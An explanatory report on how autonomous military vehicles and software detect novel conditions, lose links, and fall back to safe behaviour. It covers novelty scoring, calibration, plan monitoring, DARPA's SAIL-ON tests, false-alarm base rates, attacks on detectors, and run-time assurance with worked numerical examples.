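# How autonomous military systems decide when conditions change and objectives conflict

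## What autonomous military systems decide, and how conditions depart from the plan

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions to carry out an assigned mission for some period without step-by-step human direction. Military examples include aircraft, boats, ground vehicles and planning software used at a headquarters. The definition includes an unarmed boat that searches a stretch of sea on its own, but excludes an armed drone that a pilot steers by remote control from moment to moment, even if the drone has good sensors.

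Autonomous weapons are a narrower class, and international forums have not agreed on how to define them (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon's push to build AI into weapons has exposed this gap. US forces use the definitions in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons.

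Every autonomous system has an operating envelope, the range of conditions for which its makers designed, trained and tested it. A mission plan adds assumptions about the weather, the route, the fuel and the purpose of the mission. The system faces hard decisions when one of these assumptions turns out to be false.

### The loop and its three levels

All autonomous systems run some version of the same loop. Sensors take readings, software turns them into an estimate of the situation, a decision rule selects an action, and motors or control surfaces carry it out. The action changes what the sensors read next.

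An uncrewed boat looking for survivors of a sinking collects raw data from its camera, radar and satellite receiver. From this data, its software estimates that the boat is at a certain position and drifting south, and that an orange shape 200 metres away is probably a life raft. It then compares the available actions (approach, finish the current search leg, call the operator) and turns the rudder accordingly. The rule that maps what the system perceives to what it does is called its policy. Programmers may write the policy by hand, or a learning algorithm may produce it from data. Errors in earlier steps carry into later ones, so a boat with a faultless policy will still search the wrong area if its position estimate is wrong.

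The "probably" in that estimate needs to be expressed as a calibrated probability, meaning that the confidence the system reports matches how often it is right. Among all the shapes that the software labels as rafts with 80 per cent confidence, about 80 in 100 should turn out to be rafts. For the decision stage, people supply objectives, which the system pursues as far as possible (cover the most sea before dark), and constraints, which any acceptable plan must respect (keep enough fuel to return).

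The loop runs at three levels, which arguments about autonomy often confuse. Movement control keeps the boat on its heading and clear of rocks, with corrections many times a minute. Task control determines how to search one square of sea, including the spacing of the legs, when to slow down and which shapes to inspect more closely. Task choice determines whether to keep searching, stand by a raft, relay radio messages for another vessel or go home. A single event can affect each level differently. In a strong current, the movement controller adjusts the rudder by a few degrees. The current also spoils the search pattern if the pattern assumed still water, because the survivors are drifting too. The boat burns more fuel as well, so it may have to give up one of two areas it could otherwise have covered.

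Engineers often write a task as a behaviour tree, a branching diagram that the software executes. The tips of the branches are actions ("follow the next search leg") or conditions ("fuel above reserve"), and the inner nodes set the order in which the software tries them. One type of node runs its branches in sequence and stops if one fails; another tries its branches in turn until one succeeds. The software re-runs the tree continually, so when a search boat's fuel drops below the reserve, the boat turns for home on the next pass without anyone having to interrupt the search.

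A classical behaviour tree can react quickly to low fuel, but it holds only the responses that somebody put into it, so it has no branch for a search that no longer makes sense. Rostamnia, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems*, reviewed 31 studies of behaviour trees and adaptation, and checked their findings with the studies' authors, a questionnaire and expert interviews. They conclude that classical trees are insufficient where a robot must restructure its behaviour during operation, reason under uncertainty, reinterpret its mission or learn. Researchers have extended the trees in several ways, and no extension covers all of these needs. The review concerns robots in general, and the reviewers acknowledge that their search may have missed relevant techniques. The limit on classical trees follows from how they work, however, so it also applies to a military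 vehicle that relies on one.

### Five kinds of departure

Novelty is a condition that breaks an assumption built into the system, whether or not anyone wrote the assumption down. An unusual condition need not be novel. For example, a gale is within the boat's envelope if the designers tested the boat for it. Distribution shift is a narrower term for a difference between the data used to train a learned component and the data it receives in use. A raft detector trained on summer photographs undergoes distribution shift when it is used among ice floes. A route planner with no learned components can still encounter novelty, such as a wreck blocking a channel that the chart shows as open.

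Departures from the expected fall into five kinds according to their cause, and the search boat can illustrate each.

The environment may change. Fog settles, and a camera that found rafts at a kilometre in trials now finds nothing beyond fifty metres. The boat is working properly, but conditions are outside the range it was designed for.

Damage to the boat can make the control software's model of the boat wrong even when its model of the sea is still right. If a floating rope fouls one of the two propellers, for example, the same rudder command produces a different turn from the one the software predicts.

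The plan relies on communication and navigation, and the boat may lose either one behind a headland. Losing the communication channel between a vehicle and its operator is called lost link. A boat that has lost only its link can still do everything except request help. If it has lost only its satellite position, it can request help but cannot report where it is.

Deception by an adversary is harder to detect than the loss of a signal. Suppose an adversary transmits counterfeit satellite signals that place the boat two kilometres east of its true position. The software could react if the receiver failed and reported no position, but a deceived receiver still reports a precise one, and the confidence estimates calculated from it stay high. Faults and bad weather also tend to leave traces in the data, while a competent deceiver works to remove any traces of the deception.

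Finally, the mission's purpose may lapse, for example because another ship has already picked up the survivors. Continuing the search is then useless, even if the weather is fine, the boat is sound and its satellite position is accurate. Nothing on board measures purpose, so the boat can detect the change only if it receives news from outside and its instructions record what the search was for. Human organisations deal with the same problem through commander's intent, a short statement of a mission's purpose, method and desired end state.

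Rostamnia and colleagues sort the needs for adaptation differently, into knowledge, perception, actuation, system, mission and environment. These categories are based on where in a robot's situation the need arises, so one cause can fall under several of them. Fog, for example, is both a change in the environment and a failure of perception. The scheme has no separate category for deception. It includes people and other agents who behave unpredictably, but a hostile passer-by poses a different problem from one who is only unpredictable.

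These kinds of change can also combine, often with worse effects than each has alone. A boat that has lost its communications link cannot receive word that its mission has lapsed. If a fouled propeller makes a boat turn oddly, its control system may correct for a current that does not exist. Novelty detectors, which flag inputs unlike those in the training data, are most useful for detecting changes in the environment. They rarely help when the mission's purpose has lapsed, because the camera's view of an empty sea still looks normal.

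### What sets the military case apart

Civilian robots meet fog, broken parts, dead radios and cancelled errands too. Military systems face them under four further conditions.

An opponent looks for conditions in which a military system has not been tested. A civil engineer can estimate how often a rare condition arises and decide how much testing it deserves. Suppose that a machine always fails in a condition that arises by chance once in 10,000 hours of operation. That failure rate may be tolerable, but an opponent who discovers the condition and can reproduce it at will can bring the rate close to one failure per encounter. A test record that is accurate about weather and accidents does not measure how often the machine will fail against an enemy who has studied it.

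In war, communication links tend to fail when an autonomous system most needs them, because jamming often accompanies attack. By contrast, a parcel drone loses contact mostly by accident, at times that have little to do with whether it needs advice. The share of time a military link works on an average day therefore overstates the chance that it will work in a crisis, and a design that refers every doubtful case to a person is weakest then.

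Military systems may be intended to cause lawful harm, whereas a designer of civil systems can treat any injury to a person as a failure and program the machine to avoid it. The law of armed conflict permits attacks on military objectives and forbids attacks directed at civilians, and a lawful attack on soldiers can become a crime within minutes if they surrender. Rules on weapons therefore have to refer to facts about people and their status, which are much harder to sense than distance or speed.

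Finally, doing nothing can itself cause harm. Designers give most autonomous systems a fallback, a simpler behaviour that the system adopts when its normal behaviour is no longer reliable. In civil use the fallback is often some version of halting, and when a warehouse robot halts, a parcel arrives late. If an uncrewed ground vehicle halts while carrying wounded people out of a shelled town, they may die, so military designers also have to consider the harm that halting could do. Continuing is not necessarily a better default, because a vehicle that has miscalculated its position may carry its passengers into enemy-held territory.

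### What was flying, sailing and being organised in December 2026

The most advanced American examples in the air are the collaborative combat aircraft. Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026) describes them as jet-powered, semi-autonomous aircraft meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. The two designs are General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury. D'Urso's *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a Vengeance launched a live AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the China Lake range in California at a digital target, which existed only as data. The Fury had made a similar shot in July. Before each shot, the Air Force flew the aircraft with inert missiles to check its handling, then tested the data link between aircraft and weapon.

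The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that the aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the decision to release one remains exclusively with a human operator. It also quotes General Dale White, who oversees the programme, as saying that the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". These claims concern different levels of decision. A person chooses the task and sets its limits, and the aircraft handles its movement and the conduct of the shot. Mark Shushnar, an Anduril vice president, told Breaking Defense (2026) that in the July test the company's Lattice software took in a target track, an operator tasked the aircraft to engage, and the aircraft fired as instructed.

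These tests are good evidence that aircraft, link and missile work together, but weak evidence about departures from the plan, because a digital target does what its programmers specify. The operator also relies on a track that software handled first, so human control over release does not by itself protect against a deceived sensor.

Production is going ahead before such questions are answered. Rogoway (2026) reports in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* that the Air Force has ordered both designs into production and wants at least 500 aircraft by 2032, and that Turkey and Australia have made comparable test firings with their own drones. The Air Force has also been preparing to test the aircraft and their autonomy software in an exercise called Emerald Flag, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force Prepares To Put Its CCAs To The Test*.

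A photograph published with *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026) shows the Tsunami, an uncrewed surface boat, under way during the US 4th Fleet's 2026 experimentation event. The boat's participation does not establish how much people ashore directed what it did.

Planning software is arriving as well. The Pentagon's *Release of the War Department's AI Acceleration Strategy* lists drone swarms and "battle management agents" among its projects. Where such software only proposes a plan, a person still decides whether to adopt it, but a commander who has two minutes and sees only one option has little real choice. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, would treat the whole kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports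 congressional Democrats' concern that the administration wants to weaken safety protocols and human input, after a push to deploy AI-powered systems in large operations such as those in Venezuela and Iran.

The largest organisational change is still a proposal. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of autonomous and robotic equipment across the armed forces. It is to have "service-like authorities", meaning roughly the kind of power the Army or Navy has over its own equipment and people. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a team named Project Agincourt will prepare for the command over the following year. Vincent also obtained a memorandum of 30 November that calls for a commander to be nominated by 7 January 2027 and an initial capability by 1 October 2027 (*Internal Pentagon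 memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Each service will also set up a component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). US Southern Command, which covers most of Latin America, is preparing a separate autonomous warfare command whose tasks include disaster response, according to Air University's *Southcom Establishes Autonomous Warfare Command*.

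Congress has not yet passed the legislation needed for the joint command, but the secretary can delegate existing authorities if it does not, according to the November memorandum. Myers (2026) reports in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* that the start-up money depends on a budget bill that may not pass. The Pentagon has requested about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group for 2027, compared with the roughly $226 million the group previously received, according to Inside Government Contracts.

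The command would leave people to decide what to buy, modify and send into the field. Hegseth justified it by the need for a system "that maximizes the ability to adapt", and he described a fast cycle in which operators, engineers and entrepreneurs alter the machines as they learn from using them. A vehicle that is already under way and has lost its link can use only what its makers last installed.

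## Detecting that conditions are outside training or plan

An installed response helps only if something triggers it, and programmers cannot write a specific test for a condition nobody foresaw, as they can for low fuel on the search boat. Engineers therefore add two main kinds of general detectors. Novelty scoring measures how much an input differs from the training data. Plan monitoring compares what the software predicted with what happened.

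### Novelty scoring

An image classifier turns each picture into a list of numbers, its feature vector, and picks a class from that list. Training pulls pictures of the same class towards similar vectors, so the distance between two vectors gives a rough measure of how unlike the pictures are. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, tested a detector of this kind at US Navy and Air Force laboratories. They passed a reference set of familiar radar images through a classifier, scaled each feature vector to length one, and measured the distance from each vector to its k-th nearest neighbour. They then set a threshold T that only 1 per cent of those distances exceeded. A new image with feature vector z sets off an alarm when

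‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖ > T

where z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th nearest vector in the reference set.

Another score measures how much several models disagree about an input. Classifiers trained on the same data tend to agree on familiar images, because they all learned similar answers for them. Training doesn't force them to agree on other images, so widely varying answers suggest that an image is unfamiliar. A version that requires training only one classifier runs it several times with random parts switched off. Both versions miss an unfamiliar image when every classifier or run makes the same mistake.

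A conformal p-value turns any such score into an alarm with a known false-alarm rate. The designer sets aside n familiar examples that the classifier did not train on, and scores them. If r of them score at least as high as the new input, the p-value is (r + 1)/(n + 1). With 999 examples, of which 4 score at least as high, it is 0.005. An alarm set to go off at a p-value of 0.01 or below will do so on at most 1 per cent of familiar inputs, provided these come from the same source as the examples. The guarantee does not cover how many novel inputs the detector will catch.

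All these scores miss new conditions that don't alter the features, such as a mission's purpose having lapsed, and they also flag harmless differences. Rainey and colleagues trained 50 copies of a classifier on simulated radar images with heavy added noise, and examined four copies closely. The detector correctly flagged every photograph of a small object and every image of pure noise. It also flagged 48 to 92 per cent of simulated radar images without the added noise, depending on the copy, even though the classifiers labelled 91 to 99 per cent of them correctly. It flagged fewer real radar images from similar angles, 16 to 32 per cent, although the classifiers made more mistakes on them, labelling 69 to 87 per cent correctly.

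Among the real images, an alarm did give some indication that the label was wrong. The most accurate of the four copies labelled 92 per cent of unflagged images correctly and 78 per cent of flagged ones. A vehicle that ignored every flagged image would still have discarded mostly correct labels.

Results for ships are more uneven. Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, trained classifiers on two of three ship types in satellite radar images and tested whether novelty scores picked out the third. They report AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random unfamiliar ship above a random familiar one, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. When tankers were the unfamiliar type, scoring ships by distance to the nearest class average reached 0.88 in one collection of images but only 0.48 in another.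 Each figure comes from the best of six pretrained networks for that case, which a navy could not identify in advance. Scoring ships by disagreement across ten randomised runs stayed near 0.5 in most cases. Awais and colleagues had expected this because they randomised only the classifier's small final stage.

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained classifiers on one collection of aerial scenes and tested them on two others. One small network's accuracy fell from 98 to 84 per cent on the harder of the two. Six detectors that judged a single image at a time reached an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.77. When set to catch 95 per cent of the shifted images, they also flagged 83 to 88 per cent of the familiar ones.

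Statistical tests that compared a window of 16, 32 or 64 images with the training data generally detected the shift better, and larger windows helped. But filling a window delays detection, since a drone that takes one usable picture a second needs about a minute to collect 64.

### Why confidence can stay high

It would be simpler to use the classifier's own confidence as the alarm. Most classifiers calculate confidence from one raw score per class, a₁ to a_K, with the formula

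p_k = exp(a_k) / [exp(a₁) + … + exp(a_K)]

The probabilities must add up to one across the classes that the designers listed, so "none of these" is not an option. They depend only on the differences between the raw scores. Scores of 8 for a raft, 2 for a buoy and 1 for a wave give the raft a confidence of 99.7 per cent. If fog lowers all three scores by 3, the confidence is still 99.7 per cent.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image-processing networks on overhead images degraded with synthetic cloud, sensor noise and motion blur. Under the heaviest cloud, mean accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.15, and nearly all the networks became overconfident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was below 0.04 on clean images, but under the heaviest cloud it ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, depending on the network.

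Three common remedies did not restore calibration. Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by one number, which the researchers fitted on clean images because a real operator would have no others. It left the calibration gap under moderate cloud at 0.40 for networks pretrained on satellite and aerial imagery. Averaging five classifiers helped somewhat but required more computation, and it made one network worse under the heaviest cloud. A Gaussian-process classifier, which estimates its own uncertainty, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the gap on clean images. Discarding the least confident 10 per cent of answers also did not help once the degradation was severe, because many of the wrong answers were confident.

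Lehmann and colleagues used synthetic degradations and trained only a small final stage on top of fixed networks, so a fully retrained system might do better. Even so, the networks' calibration ranking on clean images was almost unrelated to their ranking under moderate cloud (a rank correlation of 0.07). A buyer comparing them only on clean images would therefore not have identified the safest choice.

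Networks pretrained on satellite and aerial imagery were more overconfident than the others, and their internal features changed less when the image degraded. This may explain the overconfidence, because the final stage received little change in its input that would lower its confidence. The evidence is correlational, and one network had rigid features without the overconfidence.

### Plan monitoring

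A plan contains predictions. If the search boat holds a northerly heading at a set speed, its software can predict where it will be in a minute. A plan monitor records the prediction, waits, takes a measurement and computes the discrepancy

D = ‖observed − predicted‖ / σ

where σ is the typical error in normal operation. Suppose the software predicts that the boat will move 120 metres north, and the position fix shows 118 metres north and 30 metres east. The gap is about 30 metres. If the normal error is 5 metres, D is about 6, well above an alarm threshold of, say, 3.

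Several causes could produce the same number, including a current, a fouled propeller or a false satellite signal. Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, therefore separates monitoring from diagnosis in his design for autonomous agents. If an underwater vehicle veered to the right, a diagnostic component would generate rival explanations, such as a cross current or a misaligned propeller, and choose between them.

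Predictions need not be numbers. A planner may expect a hatch to be open after the action "open hatch", so a closed hatch is a discrepancy. Learned systems can be monitored in the same way if they contain a model that predicts their next observation. For example, *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* uses the gap between predicted and observed states as its anomaly score.

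Plan monitoring has the advantage of focusing on changes that affect the task. In *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues sort novelties by their effect on a particular agent. A prohibitive novelty blocks every plan the agent can make from what it knows, such as a bridge closure for a self-driving car that has no concept of a ferry. An obstructive novelty makes one kind of action fail, a beneficial one allows a shorter plan, and a nuisance offers no improvement. Their agent explores a novelty mainly when the task is at risk, because it could otherwise spend its time on irrelevant changes, such as new arrangements of trees.

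Comparing observations with a plan's predictions misses changes in anything the plan didn't predict. If the plan contains no prediction about the number of other vessels nearby, the system won't flag a sudden crowd of them. A change also goes undetected if it is slow enough to stay within the normal error, or if an automatic steering system corrects for it. The method can also miss that a mission has lost its purpose, because every prediction may still come true. For a vehicle that gets only one attempt, the most important limitation is that the alarm comes after the action.

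### DARPA's tests with hidden novelties

Researchers who choose their own test conditions can unintentionally design their systems to suit them. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, tried to prevent this in its Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON) programme. According to DARPA's *SAIL-ON* page, the agency started the programme because AI systems adapt poorly to the constantly changing conditions that troops face.

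*Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes how the programme worked between 2019 and 2023. Ten teams designed agents, and six teams evaluated them and kept the novelties secret from the designers. The test settings included Monopoly, Minecraft, Angry Birds and image recognition, as well as a separate military scenario. The final scheme had eight levels of novelty, which the programme illustrated with chess.

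| Level | What changes | Example in chess |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things that do not act for themselves | The board has more columns |
| Agents | Other actors | The opponent uses a new opening |
| Actions | How other actors behave | The opponent takes longer over each move |
| Relations | Fixed relationships between things | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| Interactions | Behaviour that affects several things | Capturing a piece also costs the player one |
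| Environment | Conditions independent of any one thing | All pieces move forward one square every three turns |
| Goals | What other actors aim for | A win requires capturing one of each type of piece |
| Events | Changes that no actor directly caused | Captured pieces return after a delay |

Each trial began with ordinary games or images. The evaluators then introduced a novelty, without telling the agent when, and left it in place. A baseline agent with no means of handling novelty went through the same trial. The evaluators counted a detection as correct only if the agent raised its alarm after the novelty appeared and not before. They also recorded how long detection took and how many trials contained a false alarm.

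Recovery was measured by dividing the tested agent's performance after the novelty by the baseline agent's performance before it. A result of 1 means that the tested agent did as well after the novelty as the baseline agent did before it. Another measure was the tested agent's share of the two agents' combined performance after the novelty.

In *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021) report an independent evaluation of their Monopoly-playing agent. Each trial had 100 games against three baseline players. The agent won 76 per cent of games before any novelty was introduced. It correctly detected the novelty in 32 to 90 per cent of trials, depending on the type, compared with 3 to 90 per cent for the best rival. Changes to attributes such as rents were the easiest to detect.

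Detecting changes more often did not mean recovering from them better. With the hardest changes to the board's layout, the agent detected the novelty in only 32 per cent of trials but won 82 per cent of its games. With the hardest new classes of object or action, it detected the novelty in 48 per cent of trials and won only 29 per cent of its games, against 43 per cent for the best rival. Holder and colleagues similarly conclude from the whole programme that performance after a novelty did not depend directly on detecting it accurately. Some agents coped because their methods had never relied on the thing that changed. Identifying the kind of novelty did not significantly help agents adapt either. People still did better than the agents on *NovPhy* (2023), a set of physics puzzles from the programme.

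These lessons apply only partly to vehicles. A Monopoly agent can lose several games while it adjusts, but a vehicle carrying wounded people may not get a second attempt, so early detection is more valuable.

In one SAIL-ON test using records from real sensors, Holder, Eaves and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties*, built a model of normal life in four homes and calculated how improbable each new reading was. Their software looked for a lasting change in that improbability. The evaluators inserted a novelty, such as visitors or a room with dead sensors, at a random point between days 30 and 50 of a 200-day record. Novelties that were harder to adapt to tended to be easier to notice, because performance dropped more sharply. By the same reasoning, a change that lowers performance only moderately may go unnoticed for longest.

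*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) describes SAIL-ON's military scenario, in which an agent earned 1 point for completing the mission, 0 for failing, and 0.5 for correctly detecting a novelty and aborting. How often such alarms are correct depends heavily on how rare novelty is.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose that 1 decision in 1,000 involves a novel condition. A detector catches 99 per cent of novel cases and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of ordinary ones. In 100,000 decisions, 100 are novel, and 99 of those set off an alarm. The other 99,900 are ordinary, and 999 of them set off an alarm too. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, about 9 per cent, are real. In general, the real share is

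πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

where π is the proportion of novel cases, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate.

An uncrewed ground vehicle evacuating wounded people might make one such decision a second and stop for a minute at every alarm. In an hour of driving, it would stop about 40 times, about 36 of them needlessly, and the journey would take about 1 hour 40 minutes. If the vehicle called an operator at each alarm instead, about nine in ten calls would be needless, and the operator would have good reason to stop taking them seriously. This is one reason designers look for responses milder than a halt.

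The detector in this example is far better than those Almansour and Tonguz tested on single aerial images. With a detection rate of 95 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 83 per cent, only about 1 alarm in 870 would be real.

Waiting for two alarms in a row would increase the share of alarms that are real. In the example, that share would rise from 9 to about 91 per cent if false alarms occurred independently. But glare that sets off a false alarm in one frame will probably set off another in the next, so the gain is smaller. Because false alarms cluster in this way, the vehicle would also make fewer separate stops than the simple calculation suggests.

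Designers can also directly control the share of alarms that are false, as *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee* (2022) does with a conformal method. But to keep that share to 10 per cent in the example, the detector could flag only about 1 ordinary case in 9,000. With n held-back examples of ordinary conditions, a conformal p-value cannot go below 1/(n + 1), so the designer would need at least about 9,000 such examples, which an armed force that has just arrived in a new region will rarely have.

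The proportion of novel cases also varies. If 1 decision in 10 were novel, as might happen near an active opponent, about 92 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be correct. A vehicle that responds to every alarm in the same way will therefore be too cautious in quiet areas or take too many risks in contested ones.

### Adversaries and detectors

An opponent can attack the detector itself. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) defines two such attacks on a detector that raises an alarm when its score exceeds a threshold. A small, deliberate change to a familiar image can push the score above the threshold and cause a false alarm, and a similar change to an unfamiliar image can pull the score below the threshold, so that the detector misses it. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also describes attacks on both familiar and unfamiliar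 inputs as a cause of lower detection accuracy.

An opponent can exploit both missed alarms and false alarms. A missed alarm leaves the vehicle acting on a wrong assessment of its situation. If the vehicle is programmed to halt whenever it detects unfamiliar conditions, an opponent can immobilise it by causing false alarms. Raising the alarm threshold makes false alarms harder to cause but missed alarms easier.

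Training on attacked examples of both kinds helps. Lyons Keenan and colleagues' method improved AUROC under attack by an average of 0.07 over the next best method. *VoteAlign* (2026), a detector for manipulated images, caught 99.97 per cent of successful attacks with 27 false alarms in 100,000 normal images. If 1 image in 1,000 were an attack, nearly 80 per cent of its alarms would be real. It was tested on attacks from a standard procedure, and an opponent may use a different one. But the attacker in these experiments could alter the digital image directly, which is usually harder to do to a vehicle in the field.

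Plan monitoring can detect some deception, provided that the prediction and the measurement come from different sources. The search boat can estimate its position from its compass and speed, and compare the estimate with the satellite fix. A counterfeit signal that suddenly moves the fix two kilometres east would produce a large discrepancy. If the signal moves the fix by only a few metres a minute, each discrepancy stays within the normal error, and the boat needs a running total of the discrepancies or an independent landmark to detect the change.

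## Falling back to safe behaviour

A vehicle that detects a problem has to respond, often within seconds and without help, so designers build in fallbacks. Some are fixed rules for particular events, such as a lost communications link. Others are separate controllers that can take over the steering at any moment.

### Lost link and other contingency rules

A lost-link rule for the search boat might make it hold its position and try its second radio after 30 seconds without a signal from the operator. After ten minutes it heads for a rally point that its operators chose before departure, and if it receives no signal there either, it goes home. Uncrewed aircraft follow similar sequences, some of which start with a climb because radio signals reach further from higher up. If the delays are too short, the boat abandons its search whenever it passes behind a headland, but if they are too long,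 it carries on unsupervised after something has gone badly wrong.

Most contingency rules end in one of four actions, and each relies on conditions that may have changed since departure.

| Action | What it relies on | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Return | A correct position, enough fuel, a clear route and a safe home | The vehicle follows a false position into a forbidden area, or leads an opponent to its base |
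| Loiter | Fuel and room to circle | The link never comes back and the fuel runs out |
| Land or beach | A clear site within reach | People have moved onto the site |
| Stop | A place where a stationary vehicle is safe and in nobody's way | The vehicle blocks a channel, drifts or falls into an opponent's hands |

A lost-link rule takes effect whenever a vehicle loses contact with its operator, whatever the cause. A boat whose radio has broken should probably go home. But if an opponent is jamming the area around the rally point, the same rule sends the boat to wait where the link cannot recover. A more elaborate rule might distinguish the two cases, but it would make the vehicle's behaviour harder for other people to predict. Air traffic controllers, for example, can keep other aircraft away from one that has lost its link if they know which route it will fly.

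The fallback rule also has to work without correction, because it runs when the operator can't intervene. On 2 August 2010 an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed US Navy helicopter, lost its link during a test flight in Maryland. Its software should have flown it back to base, but this fallback failed. The helicopter, otherwise flying normally, continued for about 23 miles and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. Operators then regained control through another ground station and landed it safely. The Navy blamed a software fault.

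### Run-time assurance

Contingency rules are triggered only by events that somebody listed. They offer no protection if the link and the sensors are working but the main controller is about to steer the boat onto rocks. Run-time assurance is meant for that case. In its usual form, the Simplex architecture, an unproven controller operates the vehicle most of the time. A monitor checks the vehicle's state, and a switch passes control to a verified backup before the vehicle crosses a safety limit.

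Run-time assurance spares engineers from having to prove the main controller safe, which may be impossible if it is a neural network. The proof has to cover only the monitor, the switch and the backup. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) notes that conventional verification of an autonomous controller could take hundreds of billions of hours of testing.

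The backup can be crude because it does not have to complete the mission. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) simulates a six-rotor drone whose backup cuts the motors and opens a parachute, after which the drone cannot resume its flight. Other designs return control to the main controller as soon as the danger has passed, or after the vehicle has met some further condition. A filter instead keeps the main controller running and changes its commands only as much as safety requires.

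Engineers are now considering the same arrangement for vehicles that use large language and vision models. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a Simplex layer in which a verified controller backs up the learned one. They would also require each learned component to report "unknown" or "degraded" when its assumptions fail, so that later stages do not treat a doubtful answer as fact. Their paper is a research agenda, and it leaves open how to use evidence about the separate parts to show that the whole vehicle is safe.

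### When the backup must take over

The backup can help only if it takes over early enough. Suppose the search boat must not enter a minefield. A boat one metre from the edge is still outside, but if it is moving fast towards the minefield, no controller can stop it in time. The monitor must therefore keep the boat within its recoverable set, the states from which the backup can still prevent a violation.

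For a boat heading straight at the boundary, the recoverable set follows from the stopping distance. If v is the speed, t the reaction time and b the braking rate, the boat needs

distance = vt + v²/(2b)

A system moving at 15 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 1 metre per second squared, travels 7.5 metres before it starts braking and another 112.5 metres before it stops. The monitor must therefore hand over when the boundary is still 120 metres away.

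A common alternative is to simulate the main controller a few seconds ahead and switch to the backup only if the simulation ends in a violation. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows with counterexamples that this does not guarantee safety. If the boat's monitor simulated five seconds ahead, it would detect no violation until the boundary was 75 metres away. The backup would then brake correctly, but the boat would still cross the boundary at about 9.5 metres per second.

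Switching at the edge of the recoverable set is safe, but it can interrupt manoeuvres that would also have been safe. The main controller might have been about to turn away at 100 metres, which a boat with a tight turning circle could do easily. Miller and colleagues therefore trained a switching rule by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards through trial and error. They changed the rewards so that a rule whose best score is not negative must be safe. In most of their simulated scenarios with aircraft models, the learned rule left the main controller in charge for significantly more of the time than existing methods did. The safety guarantee applies to the simulated vehicle, so it holds for a real one only to the extent that the two behave alike.

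Damage can break that condition. If a fouled propeller halves the boat's braking to 0.5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance rises to 7.5 + 225 = 232.5 metres. A monitor that still uses the old figure hands control to the backup 120 metres from the boundary. The backup brakes as hard as it can, but the boat crosses the boundary at about 10.6 metres per second and stops 112.5 metres beyond it. The monitor and the backup both work as designed, but their guarantee fails because the designers computed it for an undamaged boat.

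The boat could detect the damage by comparing its predicted and measured slowing, but if it first brakes hard at 120 metres, it will detect the damage too late. It could briefly test its brakes every so often and update the figure. Alternatively, the designers could assume the worst braking from the start, but then even an undamaged boat would have to keep 232.5 metres away from everything it must not hit.

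### The barrier condition

A filter needs a rule for how much to intervene at each moment, and engineers often use a barrier condition. They define a safety margin h(x), where x is the vehicle's state. The margin is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The filter then allows only those commands u for which

ḣ(x, u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

Here ḣ is the rate at which the margin changes under the command, and α is an increasing function that equals zero when h is zero. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but only more slowly as it gets smaller, and not at all once it reaches zero. Among the commands that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the main controller's command.

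For the boat, leaving out the reaction time, the margin is the distance d to the boundary minus the braking distance:

h = d − v²/(2b)

If the boat holds its speed, the margin shrinks by 15 metres every second. If the designers choose α(h) = 0.5h, where h is the margin in metres and α(h) is in metres per second, the boat can keep its full speed until the margin falls to 30 metres. If it is still moving at 15 metres per second when the margin is 15 metres, the filter requires half braking, and at a margin of zero it requires full braking. The boat slows gradually, whereas a switch would hold the speed and then brake hard.

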